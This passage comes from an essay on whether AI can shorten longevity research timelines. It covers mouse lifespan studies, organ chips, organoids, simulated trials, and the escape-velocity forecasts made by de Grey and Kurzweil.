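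### RMR2

The foundation's next study, RMR2, will use 2,000 mice and at least eight treatments, including partial reprogramming. Every treated group will get rapamycin, and the mice will receive the repair treatments repeatedly.

LEV Foundation's December 2025 newsletter, *Progress at LEVF*, reported that a pilot phase was under way. The foundation expected to start the main phase around mid-2026 and to have significant results in 2028. It is unclear whether the main phase has begun. The foundation has put the cost at about $5 million and described money as the only remaining obstacle.

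The 2028 date is realistic only if the mice start treatment soon. Untreated 18-month-old mice have about a year left to live, and mice that reached the goal would have two years. If treatment began in January 2027, half the mice in a successful group would still be alive in January 2029, though a failure would be obvious much sooner.

Eight treatments can be combined in 256 ways. Dividing 2,000 mice among all of them would leave fewer than four of each sex per group, so the researchers will have to guess which combinations are worth testing. Better guesses could save whole rounds of experiments, and a superintelligence might be very good at guessing. But RMR1 took about two years once the mice were ready, and each later round that depends on the previous round's results will take at least as long.

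### Twelve early signs of slow aging

Mouse studies would go faster if researchers could tell that a treatment was working before the mice died. In September 2026 Austad and colleagues proposed twelve "aging rate indicators" for this purpose. They compare an ordinary measure of biological age to a car's odometer, which has to be read twice to work out the car's speed. Their indicators are supposed to show the rate of aging from a single reading, as a speedometer shows speed.

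The twelve come from experiments on ten kinds of slow-aging mice: one on a restricted diet, five with different mutations, and four given different drugs. The diet, mutations and drugs initially act in very different ways but seem to produce many of the same changes. The mice have more of a heat-producing protein in their fat, for example, and more of two proteins that protect brain cells. They also have less activity in the cell-growth pathway that rapamycin blocks.

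In most of the drug and diet experiments, the researchers began treating the mice at four months of age and examined them eight months later. They needed only 10 to 20 mice of each sex per group. A full lifespan study takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000. If the indicators prove reliable, Austad and colleagues estimate that a test could take about a quarter of the time and cost a twentieth as much.

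In a related study, *Multi-tissue metabolomic signatures of five longevity interventions converge on ergothioneine*, Badenoch, Fiehn and colleagues (2026) measured small molecules in seven tissues of male mice that had received one of four drugs or a restricted diet. They trained a computer model on four of the treatments, then tested whether it could distinguish mice on the fifth from untreated mice. It succeeded in 33 of 35 attempts.

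However, all five treatments lengthen the lives of male mice, so the model may have learned to recognize either slow aging or simply that a mouse is on a drug or diet. Badenoch and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test it on treatments that don't extend lifespan.

Female mice provide a preliminary version of that test, because two of the drugs, canagliflozin and 17α-estradiol, don't lengthen their lives. Austad and colleagues report that models trained on blood from males predicted longer lives for females on those drugs too. They interpret this as a sign that the two sexes share some of the same changes, but for someone choosing drugs for females, both predictions would be false positives. Afshar (2026), in *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives*, also reports that the predictions for females in the newer study did not match how long such mice live.

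Researchers could check the twelve indicators for false positives fairly quickly, because the ITP has a long list of failed drugs and has stored tissue from treated mice since 2015. Other laboratories also need to repeat the work, since most of the evidence for the indicators comes from one group using one stock of mice.

Even an imperfect test could save a lot of money. Suppose 15 of every 100 candidate drugs work, and the test passes 90% of those but also 20% of the ones that don't. About 31 drugs would pass, and 44% of them would work. Researchers would run about a third as many lifespan studies, and about three times the share of those studies would succeed. Each drug that passed would still need a lifespan study after the test, so the first one would finish mouse testing later than it does now. The test would shorten the wait only if researchers trusted it enough to skip the lifespan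 study.

### From mice to people

De Grey argues that some treatments will carry over from mice to people much better than others. He expects little from calorie restriction, or from drugs that imitate it, because the response to hunger evolved to cope with famines, which may last a season or a year. A mouse that ages more slowly until the food returns gains a large part of its breeding life, but a human can outlive the famine anyway. According to *Geroscience A Translational Review* (2025), calorie restriction adds 10% to 40% to the average life of a mouse. The same percentage would give people another 8 to 32 years, but de Grey estimated in 2005 that they would gain two or three.

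The limited human evidence mostly supports his view. *Geroscience A Translational Review* reports that adults with obesity and diabetes who were assigned to eat less had 15% lower mortality. By the Gompertz law, that is like being about two years younger, and those people had more to gain from losing weight than most. Mice without working growth hormone receptors live much longer than normal. In 2011 Jaime Guevara-Aguirre and colleagues described about 100 Ecuadorians with the same defect, who hardly ever got cancer or diabetes but did not live unusually long. Many had died in accidents or from alcohol, so the comparison with mice isn't entirely fair.

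This is a problem for anyone hoping to build on the best mouse results. *The rodent aging interventions database (RAID)* (Peto, Floyd and colleagues, 2025) collects 121 studies in which mice or rats lived longer. Excluding one extraordinary, unreplicated result, nine of the ten largest gains involved calorie restriction or interference with growth hormone. De Grey is a co-author.

He thinks that repairing damage should work as well in people as in mice, because the evolutionary argument doesn't apply to it. That is plausible, but it removes only one reason to expect failure. People live about 30 times as long as mice, partly because their bodies already prevent or repair damage better, so they may not need a repair that helps mice. And the damage that kills people at 90 may take longer to accumulate than any mouse lives. RMR1 provides little evidence either way, because the repair treatments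 did so little in mice. The foundation says that any therapy would need substantial changes before doctors could use it in people, and that its aim is to prove that rejuvenation is possible.

Mice also die of different causes than humans do. About 80% of the ITP's mice die of cancer, so a drug that only prevented tumors could look like a very effective anti-aging drug in mice, even though curing every human cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy. Rapamycin seems to do more than prevent tumors, because treated mice also had less age-related damage in the heart, liver and tendons.

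Mouse studies can also miss drugs that work in people. One of the eight failures that Korstanje and colleagues list is a combination of atorvastatin, a statin, and telmisartan, a blood pressure drug. Statins save the lives of people with heart disease, but mice on normal food rarely get clogged arteries, so drug companies might have rejected statins if they had chosen heart drugs by how long mice lived.

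Two drugs that came out of aging research in animals have failed in human trials. Unity Biotechnology's UBX0101 cleared senescent cells from the joints of mice and eased their arthritis, but in 2020 it relieved knee pain no better than a placebo in a trial of 183 patients. RTB101, from resTORbio, blocks the same pathway as rapamycin. It seemed to reduce respiratory infections among older people in an early trial, but in 2019 it failed to prevent respiratory illness in a larger trial of about 1,000 participants. The larger trial counted anyone with symptoms, while the earlier one counted laboratory-confirmed infections, which may explain part of the difference.

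Neither trial tested whether the drug slowed aging or lengthened life. Nobody has run such a trial for any of the drugs that work in mice, so the true failure rate is unknown. For semaglutide, the human evidence came first. SELECT found fewer deaths among heart patients taking it in 2023, and *GLP-1 Weight-Loss Drugs Can Slow Aging and Extend Life Span* (Sagar, 2026) reported that it also made older female mice live about 12% longer.

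A review described by the journal *Aging*'s podcast on Castbox found no clear clinical evidence that rapamycin gives healthy people the benefits seen in animals. VITAL-H, the American trial that includes rapamycin, may provide some. Its *Trial at a Glance* gives 2027 for the start of enrollment and about 2031 for the results. The trial would take only about four years, but its results would come about 22 years after Harrison and colleagues published theirs in mice.

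## Organoids, organ chips and simulated patients

Mice age quickly but differ from people in their biology. Researchers can also test drugs on small pieces of living human tissue or on computer models of patients. These tests can give an answer within weeks or even hours without putting anyone at risk. Kurzweil expects simulated trials to replace much of the waiting that Kelly described.

### A liver on a chip

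An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue, grown from stem cells, that copies some features of an organ. An organ chip is a plastic device, small enough to hold between two fingers, in which fluid flows past living human cells. Drug companies use both mainly before human trials, to learn how a drug works and whether it poisons a particular organ. They have traditionally used animals and flat layers of cells for this.

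Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 27 drugs on 870 chips made by the Boston company Emulate. Each chip has two tiny channels separated by a porous membrane, with liver cells on one side and blood-vessel and immune cells on the other. The team ran each drug through the chips for about a week and checked whether the liver cells made less albumin (a protein healthy livers produce), leaked an enzyme that doctors use as a sign of liver damage, or looked injured. The people dosing the chips and analyzing the results didn't know which drug was which.

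The team tested 18 of the drugs on cells from two donors. The chips detected 13 of the 15 toxic drugs, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly cleared all three safe ones, a specificity of 100%. The sensitivity is impressive because companies had tested the toxic drugs on animals and judged them safe enough to give to people. Simple clusters of liver cells, which many companies use, detected only 47% of the toxic drugs for which results were available.

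The specificity is much less certain, because the study tested only three safe drugs. None caused a false alarm, but the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 63%. The team also chose the cut-off between toxic and safe after seeing the results, to catch as many toxic drugs as possible without a false alarm. The sensitivity was still 80% with a cut-off taken from earlier work, so the late choice probably didn't distort the main finding much. Most of the researchers worked for Emulate, so other laboratories should repeat the test, with many more safe drugs.

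One of the two drugs the chips missed was tacrine, an old Alzheimer's drug. Its toxicity may depend on gene variants that the two donors perhaps lacked, which suggests that a good test needs cells from many people. The other was the antibiotic levofloxacin, which seems to injure the liver in fewer than one person in a million, so the chips' negative result may have been correct.

Liver damage causes about 13% of the safety failures in drug trials. If chips caught 87% of the drugs responsible, about 11% fewer toxic drugs would reach human trials. That would save money and spare volunteers, but the drugs that passed would still need equally long trials. In the imaginary 12-year program described earlier, animal safety tests took one year, so replacing all of them with chips would save at most a year.

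Chips can also detect some other early harms. *Organs-on-Chips in Drug Development* reports that when researchers test a drug that can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm and a harmless one, heart chips rank the dangerous drug as riskier at least 85% of the time.

Aging is harder to model because it involves the whole body. *Microfluidic engineering of immune-competent organs-on-chips and their applications* notes that single-organ chips can't reproduce the flow of fluid back through the lymph nodes, which long-term immune memory depends on. They also mostly lack the hormones through which the brain and glands regulate distant organs. *Aging on Chip* describes a system that linked human heart, liver, bone and skin tissues through circulating fluid. The tissues stayed stable for four weeks, but observing forty years of aging in real time would take more than 500 times as long.

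### American policy on animal tests

In December 2022 Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0. The act confirmed that companies may use methods other than animal tests to support an application to begin human trials, as RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* explains, but it did not ban animal tests.

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal testing requirement for monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made immune proteins) and other drugs. In December it issued draft guidance on using fewer monkeys to test certain antibodies. Under a broader draft from March 2026, companies must define the question a replacement test answers and show that the test is relevant to human biology, technically well understood and good enough for that purpose, according to RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*. PharmTech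 (2026) reported in April that the FDA said it had reached its main goals for the first year.

One of the FDA's arguments for the change is that more than 90% of drugs that clear animal studies never win approval. That is true but a little misleading, since many of those drugs fail because they don't work, and neither an animal safety test nor a liver chip is meant to predict efficacy.

Some animal tests would be especially risky to drop for an anti-aging drug because of the danger of late cancers. A two-year cancer study covers most of a rat's life and every organ in its body, and no chip covers nearly as much.

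### Why laboratory-grown tissue starts young

To make an organoid from an adult, researchers usually take skin or blood cells and reprogram them into stem cells. He and Smedler (2026) explain in *Old enough to be a model?* that this erases most of the chemical marks the cells have acquired with age. Even if the donor is 80, the stem cells are more like those of an embryo, and the brain tissue grown from them usually resembles that of a fetus.

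The tissue then matures at roughly the normal human speed. *Brain organoid protocols and limitations* describes work by Gordon and colleagues, who compared gene activity in brain organoids with data from real brains. Organoids younger than 250 days matched brains before birth, and those aged 250 to 300 days matched brains around the time of birth, which normally comes about 266 days after conception.

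Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has kept brain organoids alive for nearly six years, according to NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026). Aging clocks trained on human data estimated the organoids' ages about correctly. The team also mixed precursor cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from 15-day-old ones. Within two weeks, the older cells produced cell types that normally appear after two months, as The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports. The cells evidently carry some lasting change that reflects how long they have been growing.

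If organoids kept to this schedule, growing one that resembled a 70-year-old's brain would take about 70 years. The neuroscientist Alysson Muotri told The Transmitter that even five years is impractical.

Not all of the evidence agrees. Venkatesan, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Cell type-agnostic transcriptomic signatures enable uniform comparisons of neural maturation*, built a clock from gene activity in 2.8 million cells of the developing human brain. The clock's estimates for organoids stopped rising after five or six months in the dish, then rose again in tissue transplanted into rats. Perhaps those organoids were less healthy than Arlotta's. The clock may also be wrong, because it was based only on prenatal brains and was least accurate for the last three months of pregnancy.

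Researchers can avoid the wait by skipping the stem-cell stage. *Maintenance of age in human neurons generated by microRNA-based neuronal conversion* describes turning skin cells directly into neurons that keep the donor's age, so neurons from an 80-year-old are old from the start. But neurons don't divide, so each new batch requires more skin cells. Blood cells can be turned into neural stem cells, which do divide, but *Protracted Fate Acquisition and Epigenetic De‐Aging During Induced Neural Stem Cell Conversion* reports that the cells lose signs of age during the conversion.

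Old neurons in a dish are useful for testing whether a drug repairs existing damage, but they can't show what the drug would do to a person over the next 20 years.

### Releasing the brake on human neurons

Kelly claimed that experiments on living things are slow because nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell. Experiments on neurons have come close to testing this claim directly.

Human neurons mature very slowly. In one set of experiments, human neurons transplanted into the brains of mice took nine months to develop adult features, while transplanted mouse neurons took four weeks. The human cells matured slowly even in a fast-growing brain, so something inside them must have set the pace.

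Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, looked for the cause. They first made a dish of human precursor cells turn into neurons at nearly the same time, so that the neurons would all be about the same age. As the neurons matured, many genes that help control other genes gradually became less active. One of these, EZH2, makes an enzyme that marks genes needed by mature neurons, which keeps those genes from switching on fully.

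From day 12 to day 20, the team treated precursor cells with a drug that blocks EZH2. They then washed it out and triggered the cells to become neurons. By day 35, the genes associated with maturity were about as active as in untreated neurons on day 50, so the treated neurons took 15 days from day 20 to reach a stage that normally took 30. They also fired more readily and formed more connections.

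He and Smedler describe another experiment that is even more directly relevant to Kelly's claim. Extra fatty acids increased the energy metabolism of human neurons, which then reached several stages of maturity weeks early.

So Kelly's claim is false as a general rule about cells. Biologists have sped up one slow process about twofold, and an AI that understood the process better might speed it up further. Venkatesan and colleagues estimate that the mouse brain develops about ten times as fast as the human brain. A tenfold speed-up would reduce 70 years to seven.

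But a cell that develops faster may also develop differently. When Ciceri and colleagues blocked EZH2 in organoids, the tissue produced somewhat more early-born neurons and fewer of the type found in the brain's outer layers. Support cells called astrocytes appeared too soon. In the flat cultures, some genes became active that were inactive in untreated neurons at either age, possibly because the drug had other effects. Speaking to The Transmitter, Arlotta asked whether accelerated development would produce the same brain or a different one.

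Maturation also differs from aging. It follows a program shaped by evolution, so it makes sense that it has mechanisms that slow it down and that biologists can switch off. Aging may have few such mechanisms. Researchers can make young neurons look older by adding progerin, the defective protein behind one form of progeria. Progerin damages the neurons' DNA and the membrane around the nucleus, but it is unclear how closely this imitates normal aging.

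Comparing artificially aged neurons with neurons from people who died at 80 would be a good test of whether the method reproduces ordinary aging. Biologists couldn't use the same test for 40 years of aging on a new drug, because nobody has taken the drug for that long.

### Kurzweil's simulated trials

Computer simulations could save much more time than faster cells. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, Kurzweil (2024) predicts that by the end of the 2020s biological simulators will provide "some key safety and efficacy data in hours" instead of years. He expects simulated trials to work so well that they overcome political and bureaucratic resistance.

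Kurzweil accepts that a simulation could miss something and make a dangerous drug look safe. But he argues that simulated trials could include far more patients, with many combinations of age, background and disease, and that getting good drugs to people sooner would save lives. These are real advantages if the simulation is accurate.

The prediction has arguably come true already, because he says only "some" data. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated how 62 drugs would affect human heart cells. They predicted with 89% accuracy which ones could cause dangerous rhythms, better than earlier experiments on rabbits. A computer can produce this useful safety information quickly. But the electrical effects involved appear within a few heartbeats, and researchers already knew a great deal about them.

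Kurzweil gave a weaker example in a Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He said that Moderna had used "simulated trials" to sort through several billion possibilities for its COVID-19 vaccine in two days. Moderna did settle on a design within days, but nobody knew how well the vaccine would protect people until the company had tested it in about 30,000 of them.

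### Three hundred imaginary diabetics

One of the best examples of a simulator that regulators trust is one of type 1 diabetes. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built it to test the software for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the insulin dose. Its equations track sugar as it moves from a meal into the blood and tissues, and insulin as it spreads from under the skin. It has 300 imaginary patients, including adults, adolescents and children, who differ in features such as weight and sensitivity to insulin.

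In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of this kind of software. Engineers could then test a new version on a computer and go straight to human trials, which were still necessary. In a six-month trial with 168 patients, reported in 2019, those using a system that grew out of this work kept their blood sugar in the target range 71% of the time, compared with 59% for the control group.

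Blood sugar is a good subject for simulation because it responds to food and insulin within hours and a sensor can measure it every five minutes, so the model's builders soon find out if it is wrong. They found weaknesses, and a later version handled dangerously low blood sugar better. Researchers can check a model of how long people live against only one final result from each patient, which can take decades to arrive.

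### Digital twins in the control group

The company Unlearn uses simulated patients in a more limited way. It trains a model on records of people who took a placebo or the usual treatment in earlier trials. The model then predicts how each person who joins a new trial would do without the new drug. The company calls this prediction a digital twin.

If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with actual outcomes, adjusting for them reduces the number of participants needed to 1 − *r*² of the original. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number by 25%. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted the method for phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a memory score. The trial is still randomized, so poor predictions make it less efficient but don't bias the result.

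The method is much less useful when the outcome is death. Suppose a model correctly divides 70-year-olds into two equal groups, one with a 5% chance of dying within five years and the other with a 15% chance. This large difference in risk explains only about 3% of the variation in who dies, because most people in both groups survive. Adjusting for it would reduce the size of the trial by only about 3%.

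Digital twins also can't replace the people who take the drug, because the model has learned only what happens without it.

### Virtual cells

Some AI researchers are building virtual cells, models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or genetic change that nobody has tried. The models are usually trained on gene activity in millions of real cells. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released one called State, trained on data from about 170 million ordinary cells and more than 100 million that experimenters had treated or altered.

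That August, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders published a comparison of seven deep-learning models with some simple methods. One test was to predict the effects of altering two genes at once. None of the models did better than simply adding together the effects of altering each gene separately. The models also didn't consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene that hadn't been altered in their training data.

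Part of the problem may have been how researchers score the predictions. Later in 2025, a team at Shift Bioscience, a rejuvenation company, argued that common scores give too much credit for predicting the average response every time. They found that the deep-learning models did beat simple methods when judged with better scores. Arc's public competition that year also had scoring problems, because some teams raised their scores without predicting the biology any better.

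AI has improved so quickly that these results are a poor guide to what models will do in a few years. The data is a more lasting limitation, because most of it comes from cells in dishes, often cancer cells, measured a few days after the change. A model that predicted those measurements perfectly would help researchers choose better drugs and so reduce *n*, the number of successive rounds, but it still wouldn't predict how many patients would be alive after ten years.

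Markov Bio, a company that wants to base much more of biomedical research on machine learning, argues in an essay that the main bottleneck over the next few decades will be the capacity to run biological experiments. Kelly would probably agree, although Markov Bio is much more optimistic about increasing that capacity.

### Learning from old medical records

Insurance and hospital records can provide real outcomes without a new follow-up period, because the patients have already taken their drugs and lived or died. In a trial emulation, researchers write down the trial they would like to run, then find people in the records who would have qualified. They compare those who started the drug with similar people who started another one. The reasons doctors and patients chose one drug over the other can bias this comparison, because they may also affect survival.

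To measure how well this works, the RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to emulate 32 randomized trials. Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported in 2023 that the correlation between the emulated effects and those in the trials was 0.82. It was 0.93 in the 16 cases where the records allowed a close imitation of the trial, but only 0.53 in the other 16. The team divided the cases this way after the main analysis, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

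Emulation tends to be most reliable when doctors choose between two similar drugs for the same disease. Comparing people who take a longevity drug with people who take nothing is harder.

In 2014 Craig Bannister and colleagues used British medical records to study metformin, the drug chosen for the proposed TAME trial. They compared about 78,000 people with diabetes who had started on metformin with similar people who did not have diabetes. The metformin users had 14.4 deaths per 1,000 person-years, and the others had 15.2. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that people without diabetes survived 15% less time, which raised the possibility that metformin slows aging.

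But the study followed patients only while metformin was their sole diabetes drug. When a patient's diabetes got worse, the doctor would often add or substitute another drug. That patient then left the comparison, so a later death didn't count against metformin. This would make the remaining patients look unusually healthy.

Later studies did not confirm the benefit. In 2022 Matthew Keys and colleagues repeated the comparison with Danish records and found higher mortality among the metformin users than among people without diabetes. A 2023 study from Cardiff, which followed people for up to 20 years, found an apparent advantage in the first three years that had reversed after five. Researchers who stopped at three years could have drawn the wrong conclusion, even with so much data.

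The Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial, randomly assigned people at high risk of diabetes to metformin, a placebo or a program of diet and exercise. After a median of 21 years, mortality was almost the same on metformin as on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 0.99. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.25, so a useful benefit is still possible. Some people in the placebo group later took metformin, which would have hidden part of any effect. But if metformin greatly lengthened life in people like these, the trial would probably have shown it.

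### From one year to forty

It is possible in principle to predict something decades ahead from short observations. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse 40 years in advance, and people trust the prediction without waiting to check it, because a few well-tested laws govern the motion of the Earth and Moon. An optimist can reasonably hope that AI will one day find equally reliable rules for the body.

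Without such rules, small errors grow. Suppose a model based on a one-year trial implies that mortality among people on a new drug will rise by 6% for each year of age, instead of the usual 9%, but the true figure could be up to two percentage points higher or lower. Over 40 years, the modeled risk of death would rise about tenfold, but the true increase could be anywhere from fivefold to 22-fold. Simulating a million patients instead of a thousand wouldn't narrow this range, because they would all share the same error.

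Even this calculation assumes that mortality on the drug follows a steady curve. The model will predict a late cancer only if it includes the process that causes the cancer, and a simulator can reproduce everyone's blood pressure and blood sugar perfectly for a year without including that process.

Developers could test their simulators on longer outcomes now by publishing predictions for trials that are still running, such as the heart attack and stroke trials of obicetrapib and enlicitide. Trials that ended years ago are less useful tests, because an AI may have learned their results from published papers. A simulator that had predicted pelacarsen's failure in advance, when the genetic evidence pointed toward success, would deserve serious attention.

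A good record of predicting the effects of cholesterol drugs would justify more trust in predictions about other cholesterol drugs, but it would be little reason to trust predictions about partial reprogramming. Developers have only about eight months of human experience with partial reprogramming against which to check a forty-year prediction.

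## Longevity escape velocity and the forecasts of Kurzweil and de Grey

Longevity escape velocity is the condition in which medicine improves fast enough that a person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking. For example, a person who takes a new treatment at 60 needs it to work for only ten years, rather than forty, if a better one arrives by then.

Something similar already happens on a small scale. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, imagines a child in the 1950s who avoids polio because of the new vaccine. In the 2000s the same person takes statins, which didn't exist in the 1950s, and so lives long enough to get a cancer treatment from the 2020s. De Grey and Kurzweil both expect such treatments to arrive so quickly that people stop dying of old age.

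### When the risk of death stops rising

De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, worked out how fast medicine would have to improve. Growing older raises a person's risk of death, while medical progress lowers the risk at any given age. Let *h* be someone's hazard today, *b* the yearly rate at which mortality rises with age, and *r* the yearly rate at which progress reduces it. After *t* years the person is *t* years older and medicine is *t* years better, so the hazard is

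*h* × e^((*b* − *r*)*t*).

With no progress, *r* is zero and this is the ordinary Gompertz law. If *r* is smaller than *b*, the hazard still rises, but more slowly. If *r* equals *b*, the hazard stays constant, and if *r* is larger, the hazard falls every year. Mortality that doubles every eight years gives a *b* of about 8.7%. De Grey used a round figure of 10%.

If a person's annual risk of death stopped rising with age, their remaining life expectancy would depend on the level at which it stopped. A 70-year-old whose risk stayed at 2% a year could expect to live another 50 years, but a 90-year-old whose risk stayed at 11% could expect only about nine.

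De Grey also considered what would happen if mortality at every age fell by 10% a year forever. In that case, 64% of people who were 60 at the start would never die, compared with 34% of 70-year-olds, 8% of 80-year-olds and 0.2% of 90-year-olds. The assumption is unrealistic, since even deaths from car crashes and murder would have to fall towards zero, but the calculation shows how much a few years' difference in age would matter. This is why de Grey wrote that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

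### How fast mortality falls today

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues measured changes in mortality across 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019 (*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, 2026). The table gives the average yearly fall in the probability of dying within each age range.

| Ages | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
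| 35 to 54 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 55 to 74 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 75 to 84 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The annual decline in mortality at a given age, *r*, has been roughly 1% to 2%, far below the 8.7% needed to keep a person's mortality from rising as they age. At 1.5%, a person's mortality doubles about every ten years instead of every eight.

By the Gompertz law, a 1.5% fall in mortality adds about two months to life expectancy, which is fairly close to the recorded gains. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports that life expectancy rose by an average of 0.23 years annually from 1990 to 2011 and 0.15 years annually from 2011 to 2019. Escape velocity would require life expectancy to rise by a full year every year, about six times the present rate.

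Some people expect more than a sixfold acceleration. Steele quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as predicting that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. If mortality also fell ten times as fast, *r* would be about 15%, well above escape velocity. But Amodei's prediction is about discoveries, which don't reduce mortality until patients can get the resulting treatments. Some of the past fall in mortality also came from people giving up smoking, which is a one-time gain.

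### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil defines escape velocity as the point when people can add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. If mortality follows the Gompertz law and falls equally at all ages, this is nearly the same as de Grey's condition, because life expectancy rises by about one year per year when *r* equals *b*.

Kurzweil's version is looser because it doesn't require the progress to last. American life expectancy at birth rose by 1.1 years in 2022, mainly because fewer people died of COVID-19, so a gain of more than a year in a single year doesn't show that people are escaping aging. Kurzweil also applies his forecast only to "the most diligent and informed people", a group for which there are no published life tables.

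De Grey has since changed his definition of escape velocity from avoiding death to avoiding disease. In an interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024), he defines it as the minimum rate of improvement that would let people on the latest medicines avoid age-related chronic conditions indefinitely. This is harder to achieve, since people can live for decades with arthritis or diabetes.

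According to the Wikipedia article *Longevity escape velocity*, Kurzweil expects people to reach escape velocity before they realize it. He is probably right, if they reach it at all, because even a treatment that stopped aging completely would take years to show up clearly in death rates.

### The forecasts so far

The table lists the two men's main forecasts. "Escape" means longevity escape velocity, and "even odds" means a 50% chance.

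| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | De Grey | Robust mouse rejuvenation by 2014 | About $100 million a year | Not reached, condition not met |
| 2004 | De Grey | Human rejuvenation in 25 to 100 years | None | Not due |
| 2006 | De Grey | Even odds of escape by 2031 to 2036 | Good funding for ten years | Not due |
| 2009 | Kurzweil | Escape by about 2024 | None | Missed |
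| 2016 | Kurzweil | Escape by about 2029 | None | Not due |
| About 2019 | De Grey | Nearly all key therapies in human trials by 2021 | None | Partly met at best |
| 2021 | De Grey | Even odds of escape by 2036 | None | Not due |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | Escape by about 2030 | Only for the most diligent | Not due |
| 2026 | Kurzweil | Escape by about 2032 | None | Not due |
| 2026 | De Grey | Even odds of escape by 2038 to 2041 | None | Not due |

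De Grey's mouse forecast is hard to judge because he never received the funding he asked for. Around 2019 his foundation had about $5 million a year, a twentieth of that amount. Twelve years after the deadline, his best mice are still far short of the target, even though he has lowered it from trebling their remaining lifespan to doubling it. He has since said that he would have had at least an 80% chance of success with funding on the scale of Calico, Google's aging company. Calico has had such funding since 2013 and has not announced any mice that meet the target, but it has mostly pursued ideas other than his.

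De Grey attached no condition to his forecast about human trials. In a talk, *Rejuvenation Technology*, he divided the damage of aging into seven types, including lost cells, cells that fail to die and stiffening tissue. He expected "all — or at least almost all" of the key technologies for repairing them to reach clinical trials by 2021. Some did, including drugs against senescent cells and transplants of new neurons. But nobody had begun a human trial of an enzyme to break glucosepane, a chemical link thought to contribute heavily to stiffening in old tissue.

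Entering a trial was also an easy goal to meet. In the same talk, de Grey praised Unity Biotechnology, whose drug UBX0101 had just shown what he called "really good efficacy" in phase 1. The drug did no better than a placebo in 2020.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2024 was clearly wrong. Life expectancy was rising by months per year, and no drug had been shown to lengthen the lives of healthy people, even those who took diligent care of themselves. His later forecasts are consistent with each other. In 2024, he gave *The Economist* a range of 2029 to 2035, according to Everlife Capital's *Longevity escape velocity*, an investment newsletter. The date of about 2032 that Ynetnews reported in 2026 is in the middle of that range.

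Both men have pushed their dates back, though by less than the time that has passed. In a 2006 talk, published as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), de Grey gave even odds of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years, but warned that unexpected obstacles could stretch this to 100. By August 2026 he was telling the podcaster Peter McCormack that it would take 12 to 15 years. His date had slipped by about six years in 20, and Kurzweil's by eight years in 17. If they keep slipping at those rates, Kurzweil's date will arrive in about 2037 and de Grey's in about 2045, but the slow slippage is no evidence that either man is right.

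### How long people can wait for the next therapy

Suppose each generation of therapy makes people biologically *G* years younger, and the next generation arrives *T* years later. If people age normally in between, they will be no older biologically after each therapy than after the last, as long as *G* is at least *T*. This agrees with de Grey's original condition. Under the Gompertz law, mortality rises exponentially with age at a rate *b*, so becoming *G* years younger every *T* years reduces mortality at an average rate of *bG*/*T*, which equals *b* when *G* equals *T*.

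De Grey put *G* at 20. He argued that a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients about 20 more years, which he called "an eternity in science", to wait for second-generation therapies.

Whether 20 years is enough depends on what researchers must wait for. The hypothetical 12-year drug program described earlier included three years of treatment and follow-up. The table shows what happens if follow-up takes longer and work on each generation begins only after the previous one is finished.

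| Years of follow-up | *T* | Change in biological age between one treatment and the next | Average speed of aging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8 years younger | Below zero |
| 10 | 19 | 1 year younger | Just below zero |
| 15 | 24 | 4 years older | One-sixth of normal |
| 30 | 39 | 19 years older | About half of normal |

De Grey's 20 years is therefore just enough if each generation needs a ten-year survival trial. Alex Zhavoronkov told Negrin Ochoa (2026), in *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, that it would also take a decade to prove that rentosertib, his company's lung drug, works against aging, if regulators approve it at all. Although he has as much reason as anyone to promote AI in medicine, he called the idea that AI has brought doubled lifespans within reach "absolute nonsense".

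Treatments that fell slightly short of escape velocity would still extend life greatly. With 15 years of follow-up, someone who had the first treatment at 60 would be biologically 64 at the age of 84, just before the second treatment, and biologically 68 at the age of 108. Anyone who survived to 228 would be biologically 88. With 30 years of follow-up, the same person would be biologically 79 at the age of 99, and would probably die before the third treatment became available at age 138.

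*G* is the weakest number in this calculation, because no treatment tested in people comes close to 20 years. In SELECT, semaglutide cut deaths among heart patients by 19%, about as much as being two and a half years younger would. If every new drug did as much for everyone, and the benefits added up, people would need a new one every two and a half years.

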